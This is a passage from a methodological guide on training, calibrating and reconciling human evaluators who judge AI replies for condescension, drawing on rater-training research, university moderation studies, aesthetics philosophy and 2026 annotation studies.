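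These results come from an easy test, in which the students only had to tell one below-average performance from one above-average performance. Evaluators often have to make finer distinctions, such as between "not" and "slightly" condescending. Because there was only one video of each kind, the executives' age or looks could also have influenced the ratings. The untrained students had no practice video, so some of the trained students' advantage may come from practice alone.

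*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a review of the wider research, reaches a similar conclusion. It combines more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review, and finds that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, but improves some kinds of accuracy more than others.

The kinds of accuracy are easiest to see in a formula. Let *x* stand for an evaluator's scores on a set of replies and *t* for the target scores. Write x̄ and t̄ for their averages, *s*ₓ and *s*ₜ for their standard deviations, which measure how spread out they are, and *r* for the correlation between them. Then:

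average squared error = (x̄ − t̄)² + (*s*ₓ − *s*ₜ)² + 2*s*ₓ*s*ₜ(1 − *r*)

The three terms measure error from severity, from using too much or too little of the scale, and from putting the replies in the wrong order. Suppose four replies have target scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One newcomer scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 1, 4 and 3. Both newcomers have an average squared error of 1. The first newcomer's error is all in severity, so she only needs to be told that she scores a point too high. The second has the right average and spread, but her scores have a correlation of only .6 with the targets because she reverses the order of the first two replies and of the last two.

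Roch and colleagues found that Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation *r*, seemed to improve most with training. *Behavioural accuracy*, which concerns what raters correctly noticed or remembered, also improved more than most measures. Both results are encouraging because a company can use a statistical model to correct for a rater's severity, but not for a muddled ranking. Training may also add something to reference examples, which reduced differences in severity in the study by Bouwer and colleagues but did not clearly bring raters' rankings closer together. The comparison is loose because the research on training concerns job performance, while the research on reference examples concerns children's writing.

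A training session combines explanation, practice and feedback. *Rater training*, a 2017 experiment, tested which of these matters, using a more demanding control group than earlier research. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the effect. The explanation made raters agree with one another more, but it did not make them more accurate than the control group.

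This result is awkward for anyone who judges training by agreement. The same could happen with condescension. If the manager told newcomers that a condescending reply treats the user as less capable than they are, the newcomers might all start marking down any reply that explains a simple term. They would then agree more with one another, but no more with the original six. The experiment therefore supports a session with a short introduction and many practice replies. If each reply took four minutes, including discussion, the manager could fit ten into 40 minutes. The standard session has one practice performance, partly because each video takes so long to watch.

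### When the target is a panel's opinion

Accuracy in this research means closeness to target scores that people set. To set the targets for the two executives, three graduate students with an average of three years' experience rated each video separately, then met and agreed on a score for each quality. A trained undergraduate who gives the poor performer 2.7 for decisiveness agrees with the three students, but the executive may have deserved a different score. Critics of this research have long complained that studies define their targets in different ways and that the experts who set them often disagree.

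The problem is worse for condescension. Suppose the manager had set a target for replies that ask whether the user has someone younger to help. Most of the original six evaluators would pass them, so the target would be "not condescending". If a seventy-year-old newcomer objects to the question, as the seventy-four-year-old evaluator does, the trainer will tell her she is wrong. After a few corrections she may stop objecting. Her measured accuracy and the group's agreement will then rise, but only because the company has taught her to ignore something she was well placed to notice.

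The manager can reduce this risk by training newcomers only on replies with undisputed verdicts, but then she can't tell how they will handle borderline ones. For borderline replies, she can aim for the newcomers to divide as the original panel did, instead of agreeing on a single verdict. The original six split three to three over whether example 4, the reply that explains what a will is, was condescending. Neither verdict is a mistake, but if all six newcomers call the reply condescending, they have probably become stricter than the people who trained them.

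*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a more elaborate way to set targets for testing model judges. Senior experts write the standards, and a largely separate pool of experts, such as scholars or journalists with decades of experience in one subject, applies them to a varied set of AI replies. This separation shows whether people who did not write a standard can apply it. The researchers call some persistent disagreement "reasonable pluralism" and ask a larger group of experts to decide those cases. The group's decision provides a label but doesn't make the losing view unreasonable, so a company that trains people with such labels should keep the vote count beside each one.

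None of this shows that the original six were right. The manager can check whether they were by asking several bereaved readers to judge the practice replies without seeing the targets. If these readers consistently reject a target, she should change it, even if the newcomers have learned it well.

### Calibration and moderation

Frame-of-reference training takes place before evaluators judge live items. Universities have traditionally relied instead on *moderation*, in which colleagues compare marks after marking and adjust them where necessary. Royce Sadler, the critic of preset criteria, later argued that universities should move from moderation to *calibration*. O'Donovan, Ian Sadler and Reimann (2024) explain the difference in *Social moderation and calibration versus codification*. Moderation settles the marks for one batch of work, whereas calibration changes how assessors judge, so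 that each can later mark alone and give the grades that other calibrated academics would give.

If an evaluator passes a reply and two colleagues persuade her to fail it, they have moderated one verdict. If she fails a similar reply on her own a month later, the discussion has also calibrated her. Moderation has to be repeated for every batch, so calibration takes less work if it lasts. Mayer (2024), in *Rationalising subjectivity*, adds that moderation also works badly without calibration, because markers with no agreed standard have little basis for settling a dispute. O'Donovan and colleagues use the word "calibration" with some reluctance because it suggests adjusting an instrument to an objective measure, and they don't think such precision is possible for a quality like "highly analytical".

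British universities have tried calibration meetings for external examiners, the academics who check standards at other institutions. Advance HE's *Calibration Standards* (2018) reports on meetings in geography, music, law, chemistry and veterinary education. In one format, participants mark several pieces of student work alone and share their marks anonymously. They then discuss the work, first in small groups and then all together, and try to agree on the standard each piece has reached.

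The organisers recommend at least 12 participants and a facilitator who knows the subject. They ask for broad grades instead of percentages, and keep judgements as anonymous as possible so that junior markers don't feel pressured to follow senior ones. Asking each group to name the three features that mattered most to a grade helped reveal people's reasons. Advance HE also suggests showing participants the assignment and its intended learning outcomes but not the marking criteria, so that they have to explain a grade by pointing to the work instead of repeating a phrase from the criteria.

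The manager could use most of this with her evaluators. With only six people in a session, however, they could probably guess who gave which verdict. She should therefore wait until both groups have finished training and she has compared the groups, then collect verdicts from all twelve newcomers before displaying any.

### Evidence from university marking

Participants liked the British meetings, but every meeting revealed that experienced academics gave the same work different marks. By then, Britain had spent 30 years writing down its degree standards. O'Donovan and colleagues list similar findings for dissertations, essays, portfolios and open-ended exam questions, and they cite 2016 work by Bloxham and others on how hard assessors find it to put their expectations into words. This is good evidence that written standards don't produce consistent marking, but it doesn't show whether calibration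 does.

The best-known test comes from Achievement Matters, an Australian project in accounting. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, O'Connell and others had two groups of academics individually grade the same three pieces of student work twice. One group took part in calibration activities between rounds. In that group, the standard deviation of the marks and the gap between the highest and lowest marks both fell. The wider project concluded that calibration reduces differences between assessors but doesn't remove them.

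Mayer says the study shows that calibration meetings work. O'Donovan and colleagues are more cautious, calling the evidence that calibration and group moderation improve consistency "extremely limited". Their caution is justified, because the sample was small and the academics graded the same three pieces both times. Someone who had just heard a colleague argue that an essay deserved 65 could give it 65 in the second round without having learned anything that would help them grade another essay. The comparison group rules out the possibility that marks converged merely because people graded the work twice, but it can't show that the academics became calibrated in Sadler's sense. Advance HE also says it was too early to know whether its meetings had a lasting effect or influenced anyone who didn't attend.

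### Training reports from AI evaluation

Several AI projects from 2026 report agreement before and after training, and they have some of the same weaknesses. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 episodes of AI agents at work, and on one question they agreed on only 65.0 per cent of the episodes. They then held one meeting about the criteria, revised the guideline and labelled all 120 again, so, as in the accounting study, they had seen every item before. Agreement rose to 74.2 per cent, but kappa was still only .31, partly because both annotators answered "yes" at least 69 per cent of the time. The researchers had decided in advance to hold only one meeting, which was wise because a team that repeats the exercise until it reaches a target figure will sometimes reach it by luck.

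*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained 20 graduate-level annotators to rate AI-generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. The annotators scored each video from 1 to 5 on physical realism and on how well it followed instructions. Training took four rounds, each with a pool of 100 practice videos. After each round, reviewers checked the scores and written evidence against the rubric and gave feedback on disagreements.

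| Pairs of annotators | First round | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave identical scores | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Came within one point | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| Average gap in points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Agreement in the first round was worse than it looks, because two people picking 2, 3 or 4 at random would give identical scores 33 per cent of the time and come within a point of each other 78 per cent of the time. The improvement was large but came late, and a team that tracked only identical scores might have given up after the third round.

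Agreement can also rise without any improvement in judgment if annotators learn that extreme scores attract criticism and keep to the middle of the scale. Two people choosing at random between 3 and 4 would match half the time. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain here, because the finished collection includes scores across the full range, but a coefficient that corrects for chance, or a comparison with target scores, would have ruled it out more firmly. The study also had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice without feedback.

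Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, did compare annotators with targets. In a study close to the bereavement case, they asked whether AI replies to distressed users support people's own thinking or take it over. Three clinical experts wrote a scheme of 20 attributes, such as how directive a reply is and whether its empathy fits what the user said. Seven reviewers on graduate psychology programmes then scored replies independently, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and scored independently again. Each round produced up to 400 scores per reviewer to compare with the experts' consensus.

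Six of the seven reviewers moved closer to the experts, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points. Their average match rose from 74.2 to 78.8 per cent, a gain of 4.6 points. The seventh fell by 0.9 points to 69.0 per cent, and the researchers excluded that reviewer from the final panel. This was reasonable for the benchmark, but it makes the workshop look more effective than it was, because the average gain for everyone who attended was 3.8 points. With 400 scores a round, a change of less than about 6 points in one reviewer's match could easily be chance, and only two reviewers clearly exceeded that. Those two had been among the weakest in the first round, and the weakest results are the most likely to be partly due to bad luck.

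The paper describes the second round once as using a different set of conversations and once as part of a calibration on the same ten user messages. Reviewers may have remembered the discussion if the conversations were the same, or the second set may have been easier if they were different. Introducing the reviewers to the task and running the reliability workshops took only 15 of the project's 218 hours of human work.

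In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) first had experts use sample conversations to test draft rubrics for skills such as collaboration. The team then revised the rubrics wherever agreement was low or the experts found the wording ambiguous. It makes sense to do this before training raters, because disagreement caused by an unclear rubric will otherwise look like the raters' fault.

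Good instructions may not be enough for someone who missed the earlier discussions. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two who had worked on previous rounds. The newcomer's agreement with them on whether a text was stigmatising was .08 and .11 (Gwet's AC1), little better than chance. More discussion and another revision of the guidelines followed.

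A qualifying test can catch a newcomer like this before live work begins. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, admitted only annotators who reached a kappa of .65. All 14 candidates passed, scoring from .66 to .81. Annotators whose work later fell below the required level had to stop, retrain on the relevant ambiguous cases and qualify again. A fixed kappa is a fair pass mark only if every candidate judges the same mix of items.

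### Telling learning from memorising

Newcomers who have seen the answer to a practice reply can repeat it without understanding it, so the manager has to test them on replies they have never seen or discussed. Mayer's training programme for a network of colleges does this. Markers study the criteria, read marked examples with a panel's commentary, and fill in missing marks for further examples. They then mark two fresh samples. If both overall marks are within 5 of the panel's, they can start work. Otherwise they see the panel's reasons and try two more samples. Anyone who fails again gets help from a colleague.

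A marker can easily pass a test of two samples by luck. Suppose she lands within 5 marks of the panel on 60 per cent of all work and learns nothing from the feedback. Her chance of passing the first test is .6 × .6 = .36. If she fails, she has the same chance on a second test, so her overall chance is .36 + .64 × .36, or about .59. More than half of such markers would start work, although they differ from the panel by more than 5 marks on two pieces in five. A test with 20 or 30 short replies takes an evaluator under an hour and is much harder to pass by luck.

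Scores on unseen replies can also rise without training, because newcomers get used to the task or the second set of replies is easier. The manager can allow for both by comparing the six newcomers in the first session with the six still waiting for theirs, provided she split the twelve at random. All twelve judge 40 new replies before the first session, another 40 the day after it, and 40 more six weeks later. The waiting group has its training after that. The table uses invented figures to show the percentage of verdicts that match the original panel's.

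| | Before | The day after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group | 62 | 78 | 74 |
| Waiting group | 63 | 69 | 70 |

By the next day, the trained group had gained 16 points and the waiting group had gained 6 without any training, so the session accounted for about 10 points. Six weeks later, the trained group was still 12 points above its starting level, but the waiting group was 7 points above its own, so the benefit of training had fallen by half, to 5 points. Without a waiting group, a manager would have concluded that three-quarters of the gain had lasted.

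If the judgements were independent, a comparison between two groups of six people with 40 replies each would have a margin of error of about 12 points, which is larger than either benefit. The manager would have to combine several intakes before trusting the result. She would also need 120 unseen replies with agreed verdicts, and preparing those would take the original panel longer than the training.

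Some of the unseen replies should cover different subjects from the practice replies. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that calibration discussions nearly always concern one type of assignment, and that nobody knows how well academics apply the standard to other types. If all the practice replies concerned banks and forms, the test should include some about funerals or what to tell a child. A newcomer may agree with the panel on every reply about paperwork and still miss the condescension in one that helps a father explain a death to his daughter.

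## Discussing disputed cases

Trained evaluators will still disagree about some replies. In the invented case, they disagree about the reply to the woman of seventy-one who had sorted out her late husband's pension. It says "Well done, that was very brave of you" and then lists three sensible steps. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most condescending, evaluators B and C give it a 2, A gives it a 4 and D gives it a 5. All four have read the whole conversation and stand by their scores, so the manager asks them to discuss it. D can't prove that the reply is condescending, and it isn't obvious what she could say to change B's mind.

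### How one person gets another to notice something

Sibley asked how critics often bring people to see that a vase is graceful by talking about it, when talking can't make anyone see that a book is brown. He listed seven things critics do. The table illustrates each with invented remarks about the disputed reply.

| What a critic does | What D could do |
|---|---|
| Points out a plain feature | "The praise comes before the answer, and all she did was deal with some forms." |
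| Names the quality itself | "Read the first line again. It's patronising." |
| Links the two | "'Well done', then 'very brave', to a woman of seventy-one. Doesn't that put the assistant above her?" |
| Uses a simile or metaphor | "It's like the sticker a dentist gives a child." |
| Compares, contrasts or recalls | "Suppose it had said, 'That's a big job out of the way.'" |
| Repeats the point and varies it | "It's a pat on the head. It's a gold star." |
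| Uses voice and gesture | She reads the line aloud as she hears it. |

Pointing out a feature can help someone who has missed it, or who has seen it without considering its significance. Sibley illustrated both cases with Bruegel's painting of the fall of Icarus. One viewer may have missed the tiny figure of Icarus. Another may have seen the ploughman without considering that he, like everyone else in the picture, is carrying on with his work and hasn't noticed the fall. Similarly, B has certainly read the words "well done", but she may not have considered that the user never said the pension was difficult. Sibley thought different people may need different clues, so D should try several.

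Comparisons depend on what the listener has experienced. Sibley's critic likens the light in a painting to summer evenings in Norfolk, which means little to someone who has never seen one. If B has taken her elderly father to a clinic, D can ask her how the staff spoke to him.

Reading aloud is riskier, because D could make almost any sentence sound insulting with a sing-song voice. B should read the line too, as she hears it. She can also use the other methods. She might point out that the user did all this alone, soon after her husband died, and that "brave" is what a kind neighbour would say. If D then hears a warmth she had missed, she should lower her score. Scores will tend to rise if only the objectors explain themselves.

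None of this is certain to work. Sibley said a critic may eventually give up and conclude that the listener, or the critic himself, lacks sensitivity. The critic may also send the listener away to look at other things and come back, or suspect that the listener has missed some experiences in life. The manager can similarly ask B to reread the reference examples or talk to some bereaved readers, and then look at the reply again.

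In *Critical Communication* (1949), the American philosopher Arnold Isenberg considered what a critic's reason is for if it doesn't prove the verdict. He thought that a critic uses words to direct the listener's attention to a particular quality in the work, much as one uses a name to pick out a particular person. He denied that critics rely on a general premise that works with a certain quality are good. Peters (2005), in *Evaluative Standards in Art Criticism*, sets out the argument that critics might seem to be giving, which combines this premise with the claim that a work has the quality and concludes that the work is good.

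One of Isenberg's examples was a critic's remark that the outline of some figures in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz* rises and falls like a wave. Nobody thinks wavy outlines make paintings better in general, but a reader who finds the remark helpful looks at the picture again and sees that outline differently. Avcı (2022), in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments*, describes the goal of criticism in Isenberg's account as a "community of feeling".

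If Isenberg is right, D is not proposing a rule against praising people for paperwork when she says the user only dealt with some forms. Suppose C objects that they all passed a reply that praised a man for finishing a probate application. This doesn't refute D, but it gives her a useful comparison. She can ask how the praise in the two replies differs.

Peters objects that this account of criticism considers only what one can perceive in the work itself. In some late works by Schubert, she argues, simplicity is a merit because of how it relates to an earlier tradition of complexity. Someone who doesn't know that tradition won't discover the merit by listening harder. The objection also applies to condescension, which depends on how a reply relates to a person. If D tells B that strangers have congratulated D's mother on ordinary errands ever since she turned seventy, B learns a fact that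 isn't in the reply. The manager should note whether B changed her score because of a fact or because she noticed something in the reply, since the manager can send a fact to every evaluator in writing, but the evaluators have to do the noticing themselves.

The minutes of such a meeting will probably be of limited use to anyone who missed it. A person who knows what gracefulness is can understand the remark that a symphony is graceful without having heard the symphony. But Page (2025) argues in *Aesthetic Communication* that an attempt to convey a work's distinctive character usually fails unless the listener knows the work and shares some understanding of it with the speaker. An absent evaluator can learn from the minutes that her colleagues found the "well done" reply condescending, but she needs to read the reply and the user's message to grasp how, so the manager should attach both to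 the minutes.

### The hope of agreement

D may try everything on Sibley's list and still not persuade B. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell thought that such an argument could be worth having anyway. Hansen and Adams explain his view in *The Hope of Agreement* with two of his examples. In one, a man says that Canary wine is pleasant, someone replies that it tastes like canary droppings, and the man can fairly answer that he likes it. In the other, a man says that a musician plays beautifully, and someone objects that the performance had no line or structure. When the man answers, "Well, I liked it," Cavell finds this feeble, because the man has retreated from a claim about the playing to his personal taste.

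B would be making the same retreat if she said only that the reply felt warm to her. She doesn't have to give in, but she should try to say what is warm about it. For Cavell, an aesthetic judgement requires both a felt response and a readiness to account for it. He therefore disagreed with Hume about the wine tasters who detected leather and iron. In Hume's story, a key on a leather thong, found at the bottom of the barrel, proves them right, but Cavell thought a critic is vindicated only by getting other people to taste what he tastes. Evaluators seldom have evidence like this, so D's best hope of vindication is that B comes to hear the line as D does.

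Hansen and Adams contrast Cavell's view with two stronger ones. Kant's judge demands that everyone agree. The philosopher Andy Egan holds that a dispute about taste makes sense only if the parties are alike in what they tend to value and can reasonably believe that they are. Cavell asks only that the parties hope to agree. "Without the hope of agreement, argument would be pointless," he wrote, but he added that an argument can have a point even if it ends without agreement. People can hope for something they don't expect, as long as they don't know that it won't happen.

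The philosopher Nick Riggle thinks that conversations about art should aim at a harmony of different individuals, which he calls "vibing", rather than convergence. He points out that many good conversations end with people still disagreeing but valuing each other's perspective. Hansen and Adams reply that this counts against Egan's view but not Cavell's, because people can have such a conversation while hoping to agree.

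Cavell's aim suits the manager too. If she demands agreement, the evaluators will probably agree whether or not they mean it, but they have little reason to explain themselves if she expects none. Unlike two people talking after a concert, the company must decide whether a reply like this one may go out. It can hold a vote after the discussion and record the split, without asking anyone to change her mind.

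Cavell also noticed that someone who can't get others to see what she sees may begin to doubt that she sees it. That doubt is useful if it makes D reread the reply, but harmful if she was right and gives in because she couldn't explain what she saw.

### A procedure for the meeting

The manager can reduce that risk by reserving the meeting for replies on which the evaluators seem to have different standards. More context or a clearer question will settle most of the other disputes beforehand.

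1. Each evaluator reads the reply alone and writes down a score, a one-sentence reason and how sure she is.
2. A facilitator who has not scored the reply shows everyone the scores. The evaluators with the highest and lowest scores speak first, for a minute each, without interruption.
3. The group settles any question of fact, such as what the user said earlier in the conversation.
4. Everyone joins in, using any of the critic's methods.
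5. The facilitator changes one detail at a time, in the reply or in what the user said, and asks whether the reply would still be condescending.
6. Each evaluator scores the original reply again in private and writes down what, if anything, changed her mind.
7. The facilitator records both sets of scores, the reasons and any remaining dissent.

The evaluators whose judgments differ most from the others' speak first so that each can make her own case. If the majority began, a lone dissenter would spend her time answering their points and might never make hers.

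Testing changes aloud is a more systematic version of one of Sibley's comparisons, in which a critic asks how much less effective a picture would have been if the painter had made one patch a lighter yellow and moved it to the right. The facilitator might ask, "Would it still be condescending without 'very brave of you'?" She could then ask whether it would be condescending if the praise came at the end, after the three steps, if the user were thirty years old, or if the user had written that she had been dreading the pension forms for weeks.

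Suppose all four evaluators think the praise would then be fitting. They now agree that praise needs an occasion, and disagree only about whether dealing with a pension after a death is enough of one. The manager can put that narrower question to bereaved readers. The evaluators should not turn the readers' answers into a rule, though, because even if removing "very brave" may improve this reply, the phrase might be just right for a woman who has spoken at her husband's funeral.

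A ten-minute discussion among four evaluators takes 40 minutes of working time. A team has time to discuss a few instructive replies a week, but not every reply on which two scores differ.

Two older methods for groups of experts have some of the same features. In the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, participants answer questions separately instead of meeting. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the participants revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it hard to defer to a senior colleague. But with this method, D could not read the line aloud or respond at once to B's puzzlement, and a summary that includes the average score may tempt people to move their scores towards it without having noticed anything new.

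In the *nominal group technique*, participants write down their ideas in silence, present them in turn, discuss them to make sure everyone understands, and vote in private. The manager's procedure is similar but also includes changes to the reply. If one evaluator strongly influences the others, the manager could begin with an anonymous Delphi round and then hold a meeting only about the replies still in dispute.

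Adie, Klenowski and Wyatt-Smith (2011), in *Towards an understanding of teacher judgement in the context of social moderation*, studied 75 meetings in Queensland, Australia, at which schoolteachers compared the grades they had given pupils' work. In the most common kind of meeting, teachers graded the work alone and then brought samples to discuss. The discussions frequently changed a grade on a single criterion, but rarely the overall grade. When a group without a facilitator failed to agree, the teachers often blamed the lack of one. A teacher who had been through several disagreements said that "the most valuable part was when we actually disagreed". These are teachers' impressions, and the study did not measure whether their later grading became more consistent.

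It also recorded a habit that would be harmful in judging condescension. The marking guide for one task required one explanation for a C and two for a B. A teacher decided to raise some pupils to a B because they had written two, although she admitted they might not have been good explanations. When the group discussed a pupil who hadn't made his point clearly, two teachers applied the same rule and agreed on a B. People who want to agree can easily base their decision on something they can count. The four evaluators could end their dispute in seconds by pointing out that the manager's old checklist has no item about praise, and the facilitator would then have to bring them back to the reply.

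### Persuasion and deference

In *What's the point of moderation?*, Bloxham, Hughes and Adie (2016) review how universities check marks and describe several ways markers reach agreement without anyone being persuaded. One common way is to average the marks. If B's 2 and D's 5 became 3.5, the record would show a moderately condescending reply, although B found it nearly harmless and D found it insulting. Bloxham and colleagues also cite three studies of marking discussions in which the senior colleague's view tended to prevail, and evidence that markers' decisions change when they know the mark a colleague has given.

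Scoring in private does not fully solve this. According to the review, markers who know that their marks will be compared with a colleague's may mark defensively to avoid being out of line. The manager should therefore not judge evaluators by how close their first scores are to everyone else's, because they will then start to guess what the group will say.

Sheer numbers can have the same effect as rank. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although the right one was obvious. They conformed much less often if one actor answered correctly, or if they could write their answers in private. Condescension is harder to judge than the length of a line, so an evaluator who is alone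 in her view has even more reason to doubt herself.

When the group discusses whether it is condescending to ask users if someone younger could help, the seventy-four-year-old evaluator faces five colleagues who see nothing wrong with the question. Before that meeting, the manager should invite another evaluator or bereaved reader of about her age. The newcomer may agree with the five, but if not, the seventy-four-year-old will have an ally.

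Deferring to colleagues can be reasonable. One of the Queensland teachers had given a pupil's work a C but thought she should have given it a D. Four colleagues said it was definitely a C, and she concluded that her own interpretation might be too strict. The opinion of four competent colleagues is good evidence, but she explained her change of mind only by citing their conclusion and mentioned nothing in the pupil's work. Even if she was right about that grade, she might not know what a C looks like the next time she marks alone.

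Deference also misleads anyone who later counts the verdicts. If B raises her score to 4 only because A and D scored the reply highly, the company appears to have another judgement that the reply is condescending, but it has only counted A's and D's opinions again. This is one reason to keep the first set of scores.

The manager can look for signs of whether an evaluator who changed her score was persuaded or went along with the others. An evaluator who was persuaded can usually point to something in the reply, and her answers about the altered versions should fit her new view. If B now hears "well done" as praise for a child, she should probably still object when the facilitator removes only "very brave of you". If she raises her score but finds every altered version harmless, she may have gone along with the others.

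To see whether rank is influencing the scores, the manager can have the most senior evaluator speak last or miss some of the meetings, and check whether the others move towards her view less often. The manager can also use the written ratings of certainty to check the influence of confidence. If scores regularly move towards whoever was surest, whichever side they took and however weak their reason, the group is probably responding to that person's manner. Sometimes the surest person is right, so the manager has to look at the reasons as well. If evaluators are getting tired, they should agree faster near the end of a session. The manager can shuffle the replies so that the hardest ones don't always come last, and stop when people begin to change their scores without writing a reason.

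### Experiments on discussion

Discussion can clearly help when a question has a right answer. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) tested this with a system called *Cicero*, which had online workers who disagreed about an answer argue with each other in real time. One task was to decide whether a sentence stated a particular relation between the people or places it mentioned. Earlier systems typically showed workers a general justification for another answer and gave them little chance to respond. Arguing back and forth improved accuracy more, presumably because workers could respond to each other's actual reasoning. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell that the better argument tended to win. The "well done" reply has no known correct score, so a group that moves from 2 to 4 may have moved in the wrong direction.

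In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had online workers discuss disputed cases from two tasks, one with objective answers and one that called for subjective judgement. Discussion improved accuracy but left some disputes unresolved. Whether workers reached agreement depended on how much they had disagreed at the start and why, and on how much and how well they discussed the case. A well-run meeting can therefore still end in a split. The manager can compare the unresolved replies with the reasons that evaluators wrote beforehand to learn which kinds of dispute are not worth another ten minutes of discussion.

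In both experiments, people discussed particular cases. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) also compared separate groups, in a study of grant review called *Your comments are meaner than your score*. They recruited people with experience reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health and formed four panels, which all discussed and scored applications from the same pool. After discussion, reviewers agreed more with members of their own panel, but the panels agreed less with one another.

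In an invented example, two panels of three evaluators judge the same reply, and each panel's first scores are 2, 3 and 4. After discussion, everyone in one panel gives it a 2 and everyone in the other gives it a 4. The evaluators within each panel now agree, but the average gap between two scores, across all 15 possible pairs of the six evaluators, has risen from 1.07 points to 1.2. The only difference between the panels may have been that the most forceful speaker was lenient in one and strict in the other.

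Pier and colleagues traced much of the variation to what they called score calibration talk, in which reviewers comment on one another's scores or on how to use the scale. The paper's title quotes an example, "Your comments are meaner than your score." Such talk settles what a 4 means only for that panel, though it seems helpful because harsh comments should presumably not accompany a high mark. With four panels, the study can't show how large the effect usually is, but it does show why agreement within a single panel is weak evidence that the panel has found the right answer, or even the answer that another competent panel would give.

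The company in the invented case has six evaluators, so the manager can check for this by splitting them into two panels of three for a few replies. If the panels' scores are further apart after discussion than before, she should bring all six together to compare the replies with the reference examples instead of debating what each number means.

Evidence about AI outputs is harder to interpret. The two annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* agreed more often after their single meeting, but they were relabelling the same episodes. They may have learned to apply the question in the same way, or remembered what they had said about particular episodes.

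### Settling the case or the standard

To find out which of these has happened, the manager needs replies that the evaluators haven't discussed. In an invented example, the manager shuffles 20 such replies and divides them at random into two comparable sets of ten. A, B, C and D each score the first set alone. They then meet to discuss the "well done" reply, and all give it a 4 afterwards. The following week, each scores the second set alone.

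| | Scores for the disputed reply | Average gap between two evaluators on that reply | Average gap on ten other replies, scored alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 2, 2, 4, 5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| After the meeting | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 1.0 |

B and C have accepted that the reply the group discussed deserves a 4, but they still apply a stricter standard than A and D. On the fresh replies, B and C give average scores of 2.1 and 2.2, while A and D average 3.2 and 3.7. The manager would have thought the meeting had fully succeeded if she had looked only at the discussed reply.

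Ten replies are enough for only a rough estimate. If the average gap varies from one reply to another with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, the difference between the averages of two sets of ten has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The test would probably detect the effect of a meeting that halved the disagreement, but it could easily miss a reduction of a tenth. The manager can pool the results of several meetings to get a more precise figure.

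Some of the fresh replies should contain praise and others should not. If the gap narrows only on replies that praise someone, the evaluators have learned something about praise, and the manager can choose a different kind of reply for the next meeting. If it narrows on both kinds, she should still check the average scores. B and C may have become as strict as D on everything, including replies that bereaved readers find kind, which would make their judgments worse even though the evaluators agree more.

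Discussing disputed cases may have disappointing results. Adie and colleagues cite a quantitative study by Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004), in which neither reference examples nor coordination meetings made trained examiners more reliable. Baird, Greatorex and Bell still thought that meetings might be particularly important for new examiners. Experienced examiners may already have learned most of what a meeting can teach them, and so may the six evaluators, who have judged hundreds of replies.

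Even if the standard hasn't changed, the manager can add the "well done" reply to the reference set. She should record the first scores of 2, 2, 4 and 5 next to the agreed 4, and the best reason given on each side. A new evaluator who finds the reply warm can then see that two experienced colleagues first did too, and read what changed their minds.

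## Combining ratings and keeping the standard steady

Most disputed replies never get a ten-minute discussion, and some remain disputed after one. The company in the invented case still needs one result for each reply, so the manager needs a rule for combining conflicting verdicts. She must also ensure a score from October means the same as one from March.

### Five ways to reach one result

Suppose a reply ends with the question about a younger helper. On the scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most condescending, five evaluators give it 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the seventy-four-year-old gives it 5. The company holds back any reply that scores 3 or more.

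| Rule | Result | Effect on the dissenter | Defensible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 | She raises the result from 1.6, but the number hides her objection | The company is comparing averages over many replies |
| Median | 2 | Her 5 has the same effect as a 2 | One evaluator may have slipped or misread the scale |
| Majority | Not condescending, 5 to 1 | Her verdict has no effect | Evaluators are usually right and make different mistakes |
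| Adjudicator | The adjudicator's verdict, if someone refers the reply | She gets a hearing only if someone refers the reply | Disputes are few and turn on facts or expertise |
| Single responsible judge | The judge's verdict | She can win alone if she persuades the judge | One person must answer for the decision |

The case for majority voting is partly mathematical. If three evaluators each judge 80 per cent of replies correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is correct for about 90 per cent of replies. But if each judges only 40 per cent of the subtle replies correctly, the majority verdict is correct for only about 35 per cent of them.

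The mistakes are often not independent, because people bring the same values and experience to every item. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites research in which older adults viewed ageing differently from crowd workers, most of whom are younger. A vote among crowd workers will hide the older adults' views, however many workers take part. Majority verdicts can also contradict one another. If two of three people on one panel object to a phrase, and only one of three on the next panel does, the phrase fails in one reply and passes in another, even though every evaluator was consistent.

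A single judge who reads everyone's scores and reasons can avoid that inconsistency, and she can side with a lone dissenter. But her severity and blind spots affect every result. If she is thirty-five, for example, she may not see what is wrong with the question about a younger helper. An adjudicator has the same weakness, but it affects only the replies referred to her. If the manager refers only three-to-three splits, a lone dissenter's case never reaches the adjudicator, so the manager should also refer replies where one evaluator is certain and gives a specific reason.

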